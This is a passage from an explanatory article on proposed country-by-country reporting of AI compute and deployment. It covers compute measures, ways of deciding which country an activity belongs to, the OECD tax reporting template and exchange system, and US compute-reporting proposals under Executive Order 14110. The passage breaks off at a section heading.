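# Country-by-Country Reporting of AI Compute and Deployment

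## What would be reported, and what "where" can mean

Country-by-country reporting of AI compute and deployment is a proposed requirement for companies that build artificial intelligence. Each company would report how much computing power it uses in every country where it is active, and how much people there use its models. The proposal takes its name and format from tax law, under which large multinational companies already file a yearly table of figures for each country. AI companies could not yet file such a report, because compute can be measured in several units that give different results, and there are at least four ways to decide which country an activity belongs to.

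### Counting compute

Compute is the computing power used to build or run an AI model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats it as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms, and argues that it is the easiest of the three to govern. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but AI chips are physical objects, a few companies dominate the main steps of making them, and large models need thousands of them in one building that uses a lot of electricity.

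A developer uses compute in two phases, training and inference. In training, chips process enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers as they go. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. It follows deployment, which means making the model available for use, either directly by the developer or through another company's product. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that the cost of inference grows with the number of users in each country, while the cost of training does not depend on it. Inference can therefore be assigned to the places where people use the model. A training run has no users yet, so it can be assigned only by the location of the chips or of the companies behind them.

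Computing work is measured in FLOPs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOPs. Some developers publish chip-hours instead. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800 for the main training phase of its V3 model. That figure includes the type of chip and the time used, but not the location.

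Capacity, meaning what a group of chips could do, needs a different unit. US export rules use total processing performance, or TPP, which belongs to an entry on the control list (3A090) that the Commerce Department rewrote in a notice in the Federal Register (2023). The formula is:

TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what a neural network does. The 2 in the formula reflects manufacturers' practice of counting that step as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each input. Chips handle short numbers faster, so multiplying by the length puts fast, coarse arithmetic and slow, precise arithmetic on one scale. If a chip supports several lengths, the highest result counts. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip, peaks at about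 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers, and 2 × 494.75 × 16 gives a TPP of about 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. A US rule of November 2026 sets the threshold for a licence requirement at 12 million, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates to about 750 H100s.

Total FLOP depends on how much the chips are used, while aggregate TPP does not. A thousand H100s running at their 16-bit peak for thirty days would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, though in practice the total would be a good deal lower because chips rarely reach their peak. If the same chips were switched off for the month, they would perform no FLOP, but their aggregate TPP would be unchanged.

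Analysts who want a single figure for the world's AI compute usually convert every chip into "H100 equivalents". Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, put the total above 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The conversion depends on what the chips are used for. Epoch AI later rated all the chips sold to date by how many requests they could serve at once when a model works through long, multi-step tasks. The Russian trade-press article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while peak performance on 8-bit numbers grew 2.6-fold. Memory and the links between chips account for much of the gap. In a check of the new index on one real model, Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 chip delivered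 about half the predicted throughput. Still, a government that collected only peak ratings would have missed a large part of that year's growth in serving capacity.

### Four answers to "in which country?"

Suppose a hotel receptionist in Lisbon asks a chatbot to translate a guest's complaint into English. The chatbot runs on chips in Norway operated by a French company, and its developer has a parent company in the United States. The request could correctly be assigned to Norway by host country, France by operator, the United States by headquarters, or Portugal by user location.

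Two of the four are harder to define than they seem. Every firm in the chain has its own parent, so "headquarters country" is ambiguous unless a rule specifies which firm's headquarters counts. The November 2026 US rule, for instance, uses the ultimate parent of the customer who rents the computing power, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. And if the hotel chain bought the chatbot through a software firm in Germany, the developer's billing records would list a German customer and would not show the receptionist.

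Governments have legal grounds for caring about more than one meaning of "where". *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the two main principles. The territorial principle gives a state authority over what happens on its soil, which supports the host country's claim. The nationality principle also lets a state regulate its own companies when they act abroad, which supports the claim of the operator's or parent company's home state. The country whose users' data a centre stores may also have a claim. Even with a claim, a state's ability to compel a company depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and existing treaties.

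### Who holds the figures, and who wants them

No single kind of company sees the whole chain. The table shows what each would normally have in its own books.

| Holder | Figures in its records | Figures it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | Number and type of chips, buyer, delivery address | Later resale or removal to another country; the work the chips do |
| Data centre operator | Site, electricity drawn, names of tenants | Under colocation (tenants install their own machines), the exact chips and what they run |
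| Cloud provider | Chips and chip-hours rented, by region and customer | The customer's own users |
| Developer | FLOP of each training run, tokens (the pieces of text in which companies bill use) served through its own service, accounts by country | Use of its models on other companies' machines |
| Company deploying the model | Its users and their countries, tokens bought | The chips that answer, and where they stand |

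Some firms fit several rows. Google develops models, rents out computing power and runs data centres, and according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, it owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total. A firm like that could in principle use its own logs to match host country to user country. A small developer that rents all its computing power would need its suppliers' help. Developers that publish their models for download would have even more difficulty, because anyone can run a copy anywhere without telling them.

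Records also differ in how closely they track working machines. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) summarises figures released by the US House Foreign Affairs Committee, which show requests to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026 and approvals for 879,868. Many of the approved orders were marked "not shipped". An official who treated the licences as an inventory would have counted hundreds of thousands of chips as being in China when they had not arrived.

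Authorities want these numbers for different reasons, so they need different meanings of "where". Safety regulators want to know who can train the most capable models. Sastry and colleagues suggest that compute totals could help to estimate this, and they discuss both compulsory reports and an international chip registry, though the co-authors disagree about which of their options would be desirable. Export-control officials want to know which customer is behind the chip. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency's rule aims to stop firms from getting round shipping restrictions by renting the same chips in a third country. Energy planners need to know the host country, and preferably the town. The Decoder reported an estimate that the world's AI chips together need more than 10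 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes. Industrial policymakers want to know who depends on whom, and Abecassis and colleagues fear that states without their own compute will have to choose between depending on foreign systems and falling behind. A tax authority has to know how much of an activity falls within its borders before it can tax it.

There is a case against collecting all this. Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that compute rules could expose personal data and commercial secrets and concentrate power, and that some dangerous specialised models need little compute. A table of one developer's capacity by country would help its rivals and anyone planning to attack its sites.

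### How often host and operator differ

Richardson and colleagues provide the best evidence of how much the answers differ in practice. In the second and third quarters of 2024, they searched 193 countries, excluding the United States, for data centres, supercomputers and computing clouds. They asked an AI search tool a standard question about each country, followed up by hand when the results were unclear, and checked every entry against its source. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion, and recorded 26 variables for each. Few projects published chip counts, so they used investment value as a stand-in for compute.

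US companies accounted for 18% of the projects but 48% of the value. Among projects with a reported AI use, their shares were 27% and 56%. Chinese companies accounted for 8% of projects and 5% of value, much of that value inside China. Domestic operators from all other countries accounted for 10% of projects and 11% of value. The researchers could not name an operator for 53% of projects, which made up 36% of value.

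The paper puts foreign operation at about 53% of value, but that figure seems to include Chinese firms running centres in China. If Chinese firms are counted only for the 1% of value they operate abroad, the foreign share falls to about 49%. Among projects with a named operator, the operator's home country differs from the host country for roughly three-quarters, whether measured by number of projects or by value.

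There are reasons to be cautious about that ratio. The search question asked about "sovereign" projects, which probably favoured those that governments advertise. Planned centres often have no announced operator. Investment is only a rough measure of the number of chips, since land and labour cost more in some countries than in others. The researchers also counted any firm that ran the building or sold cloud services as an operator. The category therefore includes both cloud providers, who know what chips they use, and colocation landlords, who may not know what chips their tenants own.

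Richardson and colleagues estimate that US law could reach about 76% of world compute capacity. They add the 54% of capacity that one market-research firm places on US soil to 48% of the remainder, counting every unidentified operator as not American. If the unidentified centres had the same mix of operators as the identified ones, the total would be about 88%. Both totals are rough guides at best, because the 54% describes the capacity of very large data centres in general, not AI chips.

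### National shares of AI compute

In the most recent estimate of where the chips went, dated 27 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page puts 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The estimate relies on customs records. The Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains that Taiwan's export records catch most of the flow because almost every advanced AI chip is packaged there. Yearly figures reproduced in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* show the US share rising from 60 to 63% a year in 2022 to 2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips by number but under 10% of the computing power, because its chips were weaker on average, so a report that counted chips would nearly double its share.

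An older Epoch AI estimate, based on buildings instead of shipments, placed about three-quarters of the performance of known chip clusters in the United States and 15% in China for May 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives the same shares but limits them to "our dataset". That qualification is necessary because the clusters come from news articles, press releases and similar sources, companies disclose unevenly, and Epoch AI anonymises the Chinese systems and rounds their specifications.

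Writers who cite the data tend to omit the qualification. Abecassis and colleagues, citing the cluster data, write that the United States "controls" about 75% of global AI compute, but that figure is the share of a sample that is located in the United States. Their chart for October 2025 shows 1,079,000 H100 equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7. These add up to less than a tenth of the 15 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide three months later.

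Counting compute by owner gives another figure. By Epoch AI's count, five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The US share of shipments is nearly the same, but only by coincidence, because the five own chips abroad and other owners have chips in the United States.

The estimate of the US host share is fairly reliable, since two unrelated methods both put it near three-quarters. The 10 to 15% estimate for China is much less reliable, because smuggled chips and undisclosed clusters would both make its share look smaller than it is. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reads this gap as consistent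 with smuggling. Customs records also don't show who is renting the chips located in Malaysia.

### Whether any law already requires this

No law in force on 4 December 2026 appears to make AI developers break down both their compute and their deployment by country. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union as they stood on 15 August 2026. The EU duties it describes cover documentation, risk management and information for companies that build on a model. According to the paper, the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and Japan's 2025 act relies on guidance and requests for information, without penalties for private firms. The US rule of November places its reporting duty on those who ship chips to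 five named countries, not on developers (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The finding is provisional, because a country outside those eight jurisdictions, or one that has legislated since August, could have adopted such a duty with little notice abroad.

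## Country-by-country tax reports: the OECD template and its exchange system

Large multinational companies have reported their income and taxes country by country since the 2016 financial year. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, wrote the rules with the G20 group of large economies. The five US companies that own most of the world's AI chips are all far above the size threshold for reporting, so they already compile such figures every year.

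The rules target profit shifting. Suppose a drug company sells its medicine in a country that taxes profit at 30%, while a subsidiary in a country with a 5% rate owns the patent. If the subsidiary charges a high royalty, most of the profit is taxed at 5%. The royalty is a transfer price, meaning a price that one company in a group charges another, and a tax office that sees only the local company's books has trouble judging such prices.

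In July 2013 the OECD published a plan of action against this practice, which it called "base erosion and profit shifting", and it published the final reports in October 2015. Action 13 of the plan covers what companies must document. The OECD's *Guidance on the Implementation of Transfer Pricing Documentation and Country-by-Country Reporting* (2015) describes three documents. A master file covers the whole group, and a local file covers the main transactions of one local company; the group sends both directly to each tax office that wants them. The country-by-country report goes to a single tax office, which passes it on to the others. According to the abstract of the OECD's *Transfer Pricing Documentation and Country-by-Country Reporting, Action 13* (2015), the documents should help tax offices assess risks and decide where to use their audit resources.

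### The template, field by field

*Council Directive (EU) 2016/881* put the OECD's template into EU law, with instructions for every field. The main table has one row for each country and the following columns.

| Field | What the group enters for each country |
|---|---|
| Revenues | Three figures: revenue from outsiders, revenue from other companies in the group, and the total. Interest and royalties count; dividends from group companies do not |
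| Profit or loss before income tax | The sum for all group companies resident there, including one-off income and costs |
| Income tax paid | Cash paid during the year to any country, including tax that a payer withheld at source |
| Income tax accrued | The tax expense on this year's profit, whether or not the group has paid it yet, without deferred tax or provisions for disputed amounts |
| Stated capital | The sum of the companies' stated capital; a branch's capital normally counts with the company it belongs to |
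| Accumulated earnings | The total at the end of the year |
| Employees | Full-time equivalents, at year end or as a yearly average; the group may include contractors |
| Tangible assets | Book value of physical assets such as buildings and machines, without cash, patents or financial assets |

A tax office compares the columns. If a group reports €300 million of profit and four employees in one country, and €20 million of profit and 6,000 employees in another, the second country has a reason to examine the prices that the group's companies in the two countries charge each other. The comparison works because countries already tax profit and broadly agree on what it is.

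Groups report both tax paid and tax accrued because either figure alone can mislead. Tax paid may include a settlement for a much earlier year, and tax accrued may include money the group has not yet paid.

Each row stands for a country of tax residence, which does not match any of the four meanings of "where" that could apply to AI. If a US cloud company owns a subsidiary in Ireland, the subsidiary's figures go in the Irish row, although a list of operators by nationality would count it as American. But if the Irish subsidiary runs a data centre in Norway through a taxable branch, the branch's revenue, staff and machines go in the Norwegian row. If a company is tax resident in two countries, the tax treaty between them determines its row. If they have no treaty, the company goes in the row for the country where its managers actually run it. A company with no tax residence goes in a separate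 "stateless" row.

For the staff column, the US rules count employees where the company that employs them is resident rather than where they work, according to FM magazine's *US, OECD issue country-by-country reporting guidance*. American officials thought it too burdensome for groups to establish where people work, especially those who travel. Developers would probably object in the same way to locating a chatbot's users, who far outnumber their staff and about whom they know much less.

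A group that owns AI chips includes them in the tangible assets it reports, but readers can't identify them because the same figure also covers its offices and vehicles. The chips' recorded value also falls each year as they depreciate. Computing power that a developer rents as a cloud service would not appear in that figure.

A second table lists every company in the group by name, with its country of residence and, if different, the country under whose law it exists. The group ticks one or more of thirteen boxes for each company's main activities, including research, manufacturing, sales, managing intellectual property, lending within the group and "dormant". A third table is free text, where the group must name the sources of its data and explain any change of source.

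A group can take its figures from the packages it uses to build its consolidated accounts, the legal accounts of each company, reports to regulators, or internal management accounts. It must use the same sources every year, but it does not have to reconcile the result with its published accounts or correct for differences in accounting rules between countries. This keeps the cost down, but it also makes a group's report easier to compare with its own report from the previous year than with a competitor's.

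### The €750 million threshold

A multinational group must file a country-by-country report if its consolidated revenue in the previous year was at least €750 million. In the OECD's example, a group with revenue of €625 million in 2015 did not have to report on 2016. In 2015 the OECD expected this threshold to exempt 85 to 90% of multinational groups while covering those with about 90% of corporate revenue. The OECD allowed no exemptions by industry.

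The countries in the project intended to reconsider the threshold in 2020, but the OECD still gave it as €750 million when it announced its peer review results in September 2025. Because prices have risen over the past decade, the unchanged threshold now covers somewhat smaller firms in real terms than it did at first.

Revenue is a sensible measure of size for a tax on profit, but it would be a poor one for compute, because a young developer can spend investors' money on a very large training run while its revenue is far below €750 million.

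### From the parent company to other countries' tax offices

A hypothetical group has a parent resident in Denmark, subsidiaries in Ireland and Japan, and a financial year that ended on 31 December 2025. Under the EU directive, the Irish subsidiary had to tell the Irish tax office by that date who would file for the group, though a member state may extend this deadline. The parent must file its report with the Danish tax office within twelve months of the end of the financial year, by 31 December 2026. The Danish competent authority, the office with the power to exchange tax data with foreign counterparts, must then send the report to Ireland within fifteen months of the end of the financial year, by 31 March 2027. It automatically sends the report to every member state where the group has a resident company or a taxable branch.

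Japan is outside the EU, so Denmark needs another legal basis, which the OECD's *Country-by-country reporting for tax purposes* describes. A multilateral convention on mutual assistance in tax matters lets its members exchange data automatically, but only after their competent authorities agree on what to send and how. For country-by-country reports, they do this through a standard multilateral agreement. After signing, two countries can exchange reports only once both have the convention in force, both have filed the required notifications, and each has listed the other. RegFollower, a tax news service, reports that 115 jurisdictions had signed the agreement by 29 May 2026.

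The United States exchanges reports through bilateral agreements, of which the OECD counted more than 41 in March 2024. A report from a US parent therefore probably reaches far fewer tax offices than one from a Danish parent. Most of the largest AI developers have US parents, so their AI reports would have the same limited reach if they were exchanged the same way.

Tax offices exchange the report as a structured computer file in an OECD-designed format. The receiving office uses a companion format to report errors back to the sender. Inside the EU, tax offices send the files over their own communication network. Elsewhere they generally use the Common Transmission System, an encrypted channel that also carries data on foreign bank accounts. The first exchanges took place in June 2018. The OECD counted over 4,450 active exchange relationships in February 2025 and more than 4,900 when it published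 its review that September.

### Conditions on use, and local filing

A country must meet the OECD's three conditions of confidentiality, consistency and appropriate use before it may receive reports. For confidentiality, it must have and enforce laws that protect the reports at least as well as an international tax treaty would, and that limit who may see them and why.

Consistency means that a country requires its own parent companies to file the standard template, with nothing left out or added. A government that added a column for AI chips to its tax reports would therefore break the condition, so compute would need a separate report or a change that all the participating countries accepted.

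The appropriate-use condition limits what a tax office may do with the figures. If the group's Japanese subsidiary has 30% of the staff and 2% of the profit, Japan may not respond by taxing 30% of the worldwide profit. If it tries, its own competent authority must promptly concede when the other country objects. Japan may, however, treat the mismatch as a reason to open an audit and ask for the contracts between the companies. If the prices turn out to be wrong, it may adjust the subsidiary's taxable income on that evidence. In the EU, the permitted purposes are assessing profit-shifting risks and, where appropriate, economic and statistical analysis. A ministry that wanted the files to find out who was building AI data centres could not rely on either purpose with much confidence.

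Local filing is the fallback when the exchange fails. Under the EU directive, a subsidiary must file the whole group's report with its own tax office in three situations:

- the parent's country does not require a report;
- the two countries have a tax treaty that would permit exchange but no working agreement to exchange these reports;
- the parent's country has suspended the exchange without good grounds or persistently fails to send reports.

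The group can avoid this by naming another of its companies, in a country that does exchange reports, as a substitute for the parent.

A subsidiary may not be able to get the figures, since it does not control its parent. It then files what it has and tells its tax office that the parent refused to provide the rest. The office informs the other member states and may apply national penalties. The directive lets each state set these penalties but requires them to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The preamble says governments could also treat the missing information as a sign that the group needs a closer look. The same problem would arise under a compute law when a developer has a parent abroad and a small local sales office, and the law could copy this solution almost word for word.

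### The yearly peer review

Tax officials from the participating countries check each other's work every year. They examine the law and its administration, the arrangements for exchange, and the practices that keep use of the reports within the permitted limits, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026). The eighth review, which the OECD published in September 2025, assessed 142 jurisdictions as of April 2025. More than 120 had laws requiring groups to file, and those laws largely matched the standard. The 2022 review had covered 134 jurisdictions, according to EY's alert *OECD releases outcomes of eighth peer review on BEPS Action 13*. The ninth review came out in October 2026 and again covered 142.

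Fewer countries meet the conditions for receiving reports than have passed a law requiring companies to file them. According to Dancau's *OECD Reports Record Progress in Global Country-by-Country Reporting Compliance for 2025*, 107 jurisdictions had gone through a data protection assessment without receiving a plan of corrective action as of the eighth review, up from 99 the year before. Reviewers judged the appropriate-use measures of 89 jurisdictions sufficient, up from 84. More than 30 jurisdictions therefore require companies to file but had not passed the appropriate-use test. Some may not want foreign reports, as the OECD exempts members that have no groups to report on and do not want to receive any.

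The reviewers examine governments. The tax office that receives a company's report judges whether the figures are right, and it should make the company correct any errors it finds.

### Known faults in the figures

Errors have been common enough for the OECD to publish a table of the most frequent ones. Some come from careless filing, but others came from the template itself, and the OECD's *Guidance on the Implementation of Country-by-Country Reporting* (2024) tries to correct the latter.

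Dividends paid within a group caused one of the worst problems. For example, an Irish subsidiary might earn €10 million and pay it as a dividend to a holding company in Luxembourg, which pays it on to the parent in Denmark. If each company counts what it receives as profit, the report shows €30 million where the group earned €10 million. The 2015 template excluded such dividends from revenue but had no rule on whether they belonged in profit, so countries and companies treated them differently. The guidance of May 2024 excludes them from both revenue and profit, for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2025 at the latest. Adding up profits from earlier reports risks counting some of them two or three times, which would make the holding-company countries look more profitable than they are.

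Revenue has a similar problem, which the rules deliberately accept. Groups must add up the figures of all their companies in a country without removing the sales between them. If one German company sells parts for €40 million to a German sister company, which sells the finished machines for €100 million, the German row shows €140 million. A country that taxes corporate groups as a single unit may let its parent companies remove internal sales, provided they do so in every row and say so in the notes. Two identical groups can therefore correctly report different revenues.

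Many countries tax each partner on a share of a partnership's income instead of taxing the partnership itself, which can leave the partnership with no tax residence. Its income then goes in the stateless row, and any partner that belongs to the group reports its share again in its own country. The OECD suggests a note to explain the repetition, but a program that sums the rows will still count that share twice.

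Joint ventures can also appear in more than one group's report. The accounting rules that apply to each group determine whether it reports all of a venture's revenue, a proportionate share or none. Several developers and cloud companies now build data centres jointly, so compute reports would need a rule for joint ventures from the start.

Shortening figures to thousands has caused trouble, so the guidance requires a group to write 123,456,789 in full rather than as 123,457, which a reader would take to be a thousand times smaller unless told it was in thousands.

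The system had all these faults even though its columns come from ordinary accounts, which companies already keep and auditors already check. The dividend question alone took almost nine years to settle.

### Poorer countries outside the exchange

The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group that promoted country-by-country reporting long before the OECD took it up, objects that the exchange leaves out many of the countries that lose most from profit shifting. Fair Tax Mark, a scheme that certifies companies for their conduct on tax, also objects in *public country-by-country reporting (pcbcr)* that most low-income and lower-middle-income countries are "locked out" of the confidential exchange.

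The OECD's case rests on the three conditions. Companies hand over sensitive data on the promise that tax offices will keep it secret, and a single leak could make every other country less willing to share. The limits on use also protect companies from having several countries tax the same profit by formula. These are serious reasons, but the conditions put the burden on the countries with the least money for secure computer systems and specialist staff.

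Local filing does not help such countries much. The OECD accepts it only for jurisdictions that already meet the conditions, so a country that fails on confidentiality cannot demand the report from a local subsidiary either. The threshold is also a problem, because a group with €600 million of revenue may be one of the biggest taxpayers in a small economy and still file no report anywhere.

A government can pass the data-protection test and still lack a working exchange relationship with the United States, where many of the groups in question have their parent companies. It has to negotiate that relationship, and the United States may not be in a hurry to do so.

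### Public reports in the EU and Australia

Publication would remove the problem of access, and two recent laws go part of the way.

| | OECD reports | EU public reports | Australian public reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Tax offices that meet the conditions | Anyone | Anyone |
| Revenue threshold | €750 million in the previous year | Over €750 million in two consecutive years | A$1 billion |
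| Countries shown separately | All | EU and EEA states, and countries on the EU's tax blacklist or greylist | Australia and 40 listed jurisdictions |
| Main fields missing | None | Stated capital, tangible assets | Stated capital, accumulated earnings |

The EU rules apply to financial years that began on or after 22 June 2024. A group with a calendar financial year must publish its first report by 31 December 2026, according to Tully (2026) in *Increased Publicity On MNE Taxes*. Tully, who works for a law firm that advises multinationals, warns that journalists may misread crude figures without their context. Mondaq's *Dutch Public Country-by-country Reporting* explains that the Dutch version lets a company temporarily withhold a figure if publishing it would seriously harm its commercial position. The company must disclose the omission in the report and give reasons, and a general worry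 about competitors is unlikely to be enough.

Companies can combine all countries outside the EU's two lists, including the United States, into a single "rest of the world" line. A compute report with the same rule would not show separate figures for the United States, which hosts most of the world's AI compute.

Companies' compliance so far is uneven. Some member states applied the directive early, and by the end of September 2026 Fair Tax Mark had rated 741 reports from 650 groups. It rated 54% of the groups good or better. Another 252 groups, about 39%, published figures only for the country in which they filed, such as Romania. Of the 256 groups with US parents, 57% covered at most one country and 37% rated good or better, compared with 89% of the 53 Spanish groups. Fair Tax Mark sells certificates to companies that disclose more, so it has an interest in marking strictly, but counting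 the countries in a report requires little judgment.

Dutch law may explain part of the American result. It allows a subsidiary that cannot get the figures from a parent outside the European Economic Area to publish what it has and state that the parent did not provide the rest. A parent that does not want to disclose its figures can therefore leave its subsidiary to publish a single row. Fair Tax Mark looked at 91 later reports by groups that had already filed once, and only a handful of companies tended to improve.

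Australia's tax office released its first batch of country-by-country tax reports on 12 November 2026. According to the Treasury Ministers' *World-leading tax transparency puts multinational profits in the spotlight* (2026), the batch contains 382 reports, 201 from Australian groups and 181 from foreign ones, mostly with financial years that end in June. The ministers expect more in May 2027, including many from foreign groups. They concede that high profits and few staff in a low-tax country do not necessarily mean a company has broken the law.

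### Effects on companies' behaviour

Fair Tax Mark writes that banks and mining and oil companies used tax havens less and paid higher effective tax rates where they already had to publish such figures, but it gives no numbers. Academic studies support a more modest claim. *Does Private Country-by-Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?* (Joshi, 2020) uses the €750 million threshold as a natural experiment, comparing groups just above it with groups just below. The effective tax rates of the groups that had to file rose by 1 to 2 percentage points relative to the others. The evidence that these groups moved less income between countries was weaker, and the method provides little evidence about groups far above the threshold.

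The evidence from European banks, which began publishing their reports in the mid-2010s, is also mixed. Joshi, Outslay and colleagues (2020) found that the banks' subsidiaries shifted less income after publication began, but could not establish that the banks as a whole avoided less tax. Nobody can yet measure the effect of the wider EU and Australian rules because most of the required reports have not been published.

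## US attempts since 2023 to collect compute reports from developers and cloud providers

Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the federal government where their largest clusters of AI chips were located. President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Under the order, the Commerce Department proposed two sets of rules but appears to have finalized neither. One would have covered companies that build large models or own large computing clusters, and the other cloud providers with foreign customers.

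### Executive Order 14110

The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start collecting information from two groups. The first was companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could perform well at tasks that threaten security or public health, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. The companies had to report on their current and planned training, on who held the model's weights (the internal numbers set during training) and how the weights were protected, and on the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and flaws.

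The second group was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, meaning a set of machines linked closely enough to work on one task. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power. Officials could have used these reports to add up capacity by host country, at least for the biggest American-owned sites. The order did not require anyone to report how many people used a model or where those people lived.

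The Commerce Department began with a compulsory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as building or planning advanced AI models. By September it had initial responses from major developers and compute providers, according to *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a client note from the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Federal law keeps the answers confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many clusters the companies listed or in which countries.

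### The quarterly reports proposed in September 2024

In *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that also runs export controls, proposed a permanent reporting requirement to replace the one-time survey. The full proposal, in the Federal Register (2024), kept the executive order's main thresholds but changed the definition of a cluster.

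| | Order's default, October 2023 | Proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster's peak speed for AI training | 10²⁰ operations a second | More than 10²⁰ operations a second |
| Links between machines | Over 100 gigabits a second | Over 300 gigabits a second |
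| Site | All machines in one data centre | No such condition |

The proposal counted a multiply-accumulate step as two operations, as the TPP formula does. By that count, one H100 peaks at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so a cluster would need about 101,000 of them to reach the threshold. Such a cluster's aggregate TPP would be more than 130 times the level at which the export rule of November 2026 requires a licence. A cluster just over the threshold could in theory complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in under twelve days, though real runs take longer.

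The cluster threshold did not specify the bit length of the operations it counted, a gap that TPP avoids. An H100 performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and some developers now train partly in 8 bits. A cluster of 60,000 H100s would therefore fall below the threshold if measured in 16-bit operations and above it if measured in 8-bit operations.

Dropping the single-site condition also matters for country-level figures. The machines had to be "transitively connected", so if machine A has a fast link to B, and B to C, all three belong to one cluster even if A and C have no direct link. Under the new wording, a cluster could spread over several buildings and might then have more than one location to report.

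The reporting routine had several steps. Suppose a US developer planned in April to start a training run above the threshold in September:

1. By 15 April the developer emails the bureau a notice covering everything it plans to do until 15 October. The other yearly dates are 15 July, 15 October and 15 January.
2. The bureau sends questions, and the developer has 30 calendar days to answer.
3. If an answer is incomplete, the developer has 14 days to send a corrected version. If the bureau wants something clarified, the developer has seven days but may ask for more.
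4. If the developer has nothing more to report after that, it still confirms this every quarter for seven quarters, and then it may stop.

A company's notice would have stated only that it was doing, or about to do, something above a threshold. All the detail would have come from the bureau's questions, which had to cover training activities, custody of weights, red-team results, and other matters of safety or national security. The list omitted the location of clusters, although the order required companies to report it and the proposal's introduction repeated that requirement. The bureau could have asked about location, since it did not limit itself to the listed topics. But the proposal did not guarantee location data, whereas a country-by-country tax report has a row for each country.

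It would also have missed part of what American groups own abroad. The duty applied to US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under US law, "including foreign branches". It would have covered a data centre that an American company ran in Norway through a branch. On a plain reading, it would not have covered the same data centre if the company owned it through a Norwegian subsidiary, which is a foreign company. Tax reports include both branches and subsidiaries.

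The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all of them rich technology firms, were above the thresholds, and that the survey would take new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. With 15 respondents, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one person's work. The estimated number of companies was plausible in 2024, when the training threshold was still above all or virtually all models in use. It would have become outdated as developers trained larger models unless the bureau raised the threshold, which the order required it to do when appropriate.

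### The Defense Production Act as a legal basis

Congress had passed no law requiring AI reports, so the Commerce Department relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president prepare American industry to supply the military. The act allows the government to demand reports and inspect records, including for studies of whether the country's industry can support national defence.

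The bureau argued that makers of aircraft, signals equipment and security software already used AI, and that more capable models would improve their products. It said the government therefore needed to know how many companies could build such models, in case it needed to encourage others to do so. The government needed to know whether the models were reliable, because an unpredictable model in a weapon could kill people, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. It also needed to know what dangerous abilities developers had found, because hostile states might use the same abilities against the United States.

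The first step fits the statute well because counting the companies and clusters that can produce something the armed forces need is close to an ordinary industrial survey. The bureau planned to collect the reports under an existing approval for such surveys. The last step is harder to justify under the statute because testing whether a chatbot helps amateurs with biological weapons provides little information about industrial capacity. A court might have questioned whether the bureau was using a defence law to impose a safety rule. The legal basis for collecting figures on the amount and location of compute was therefore stronger than for most of what the proposal listed.

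The act also forbids the government from publishing or disclosing the answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. This protects companies, but it would probably have prevented Commerce from routinely passing one developer's figures to another country, as tax offices do with country-by-country reports.

### Identifying the foreign customers of cloud providers

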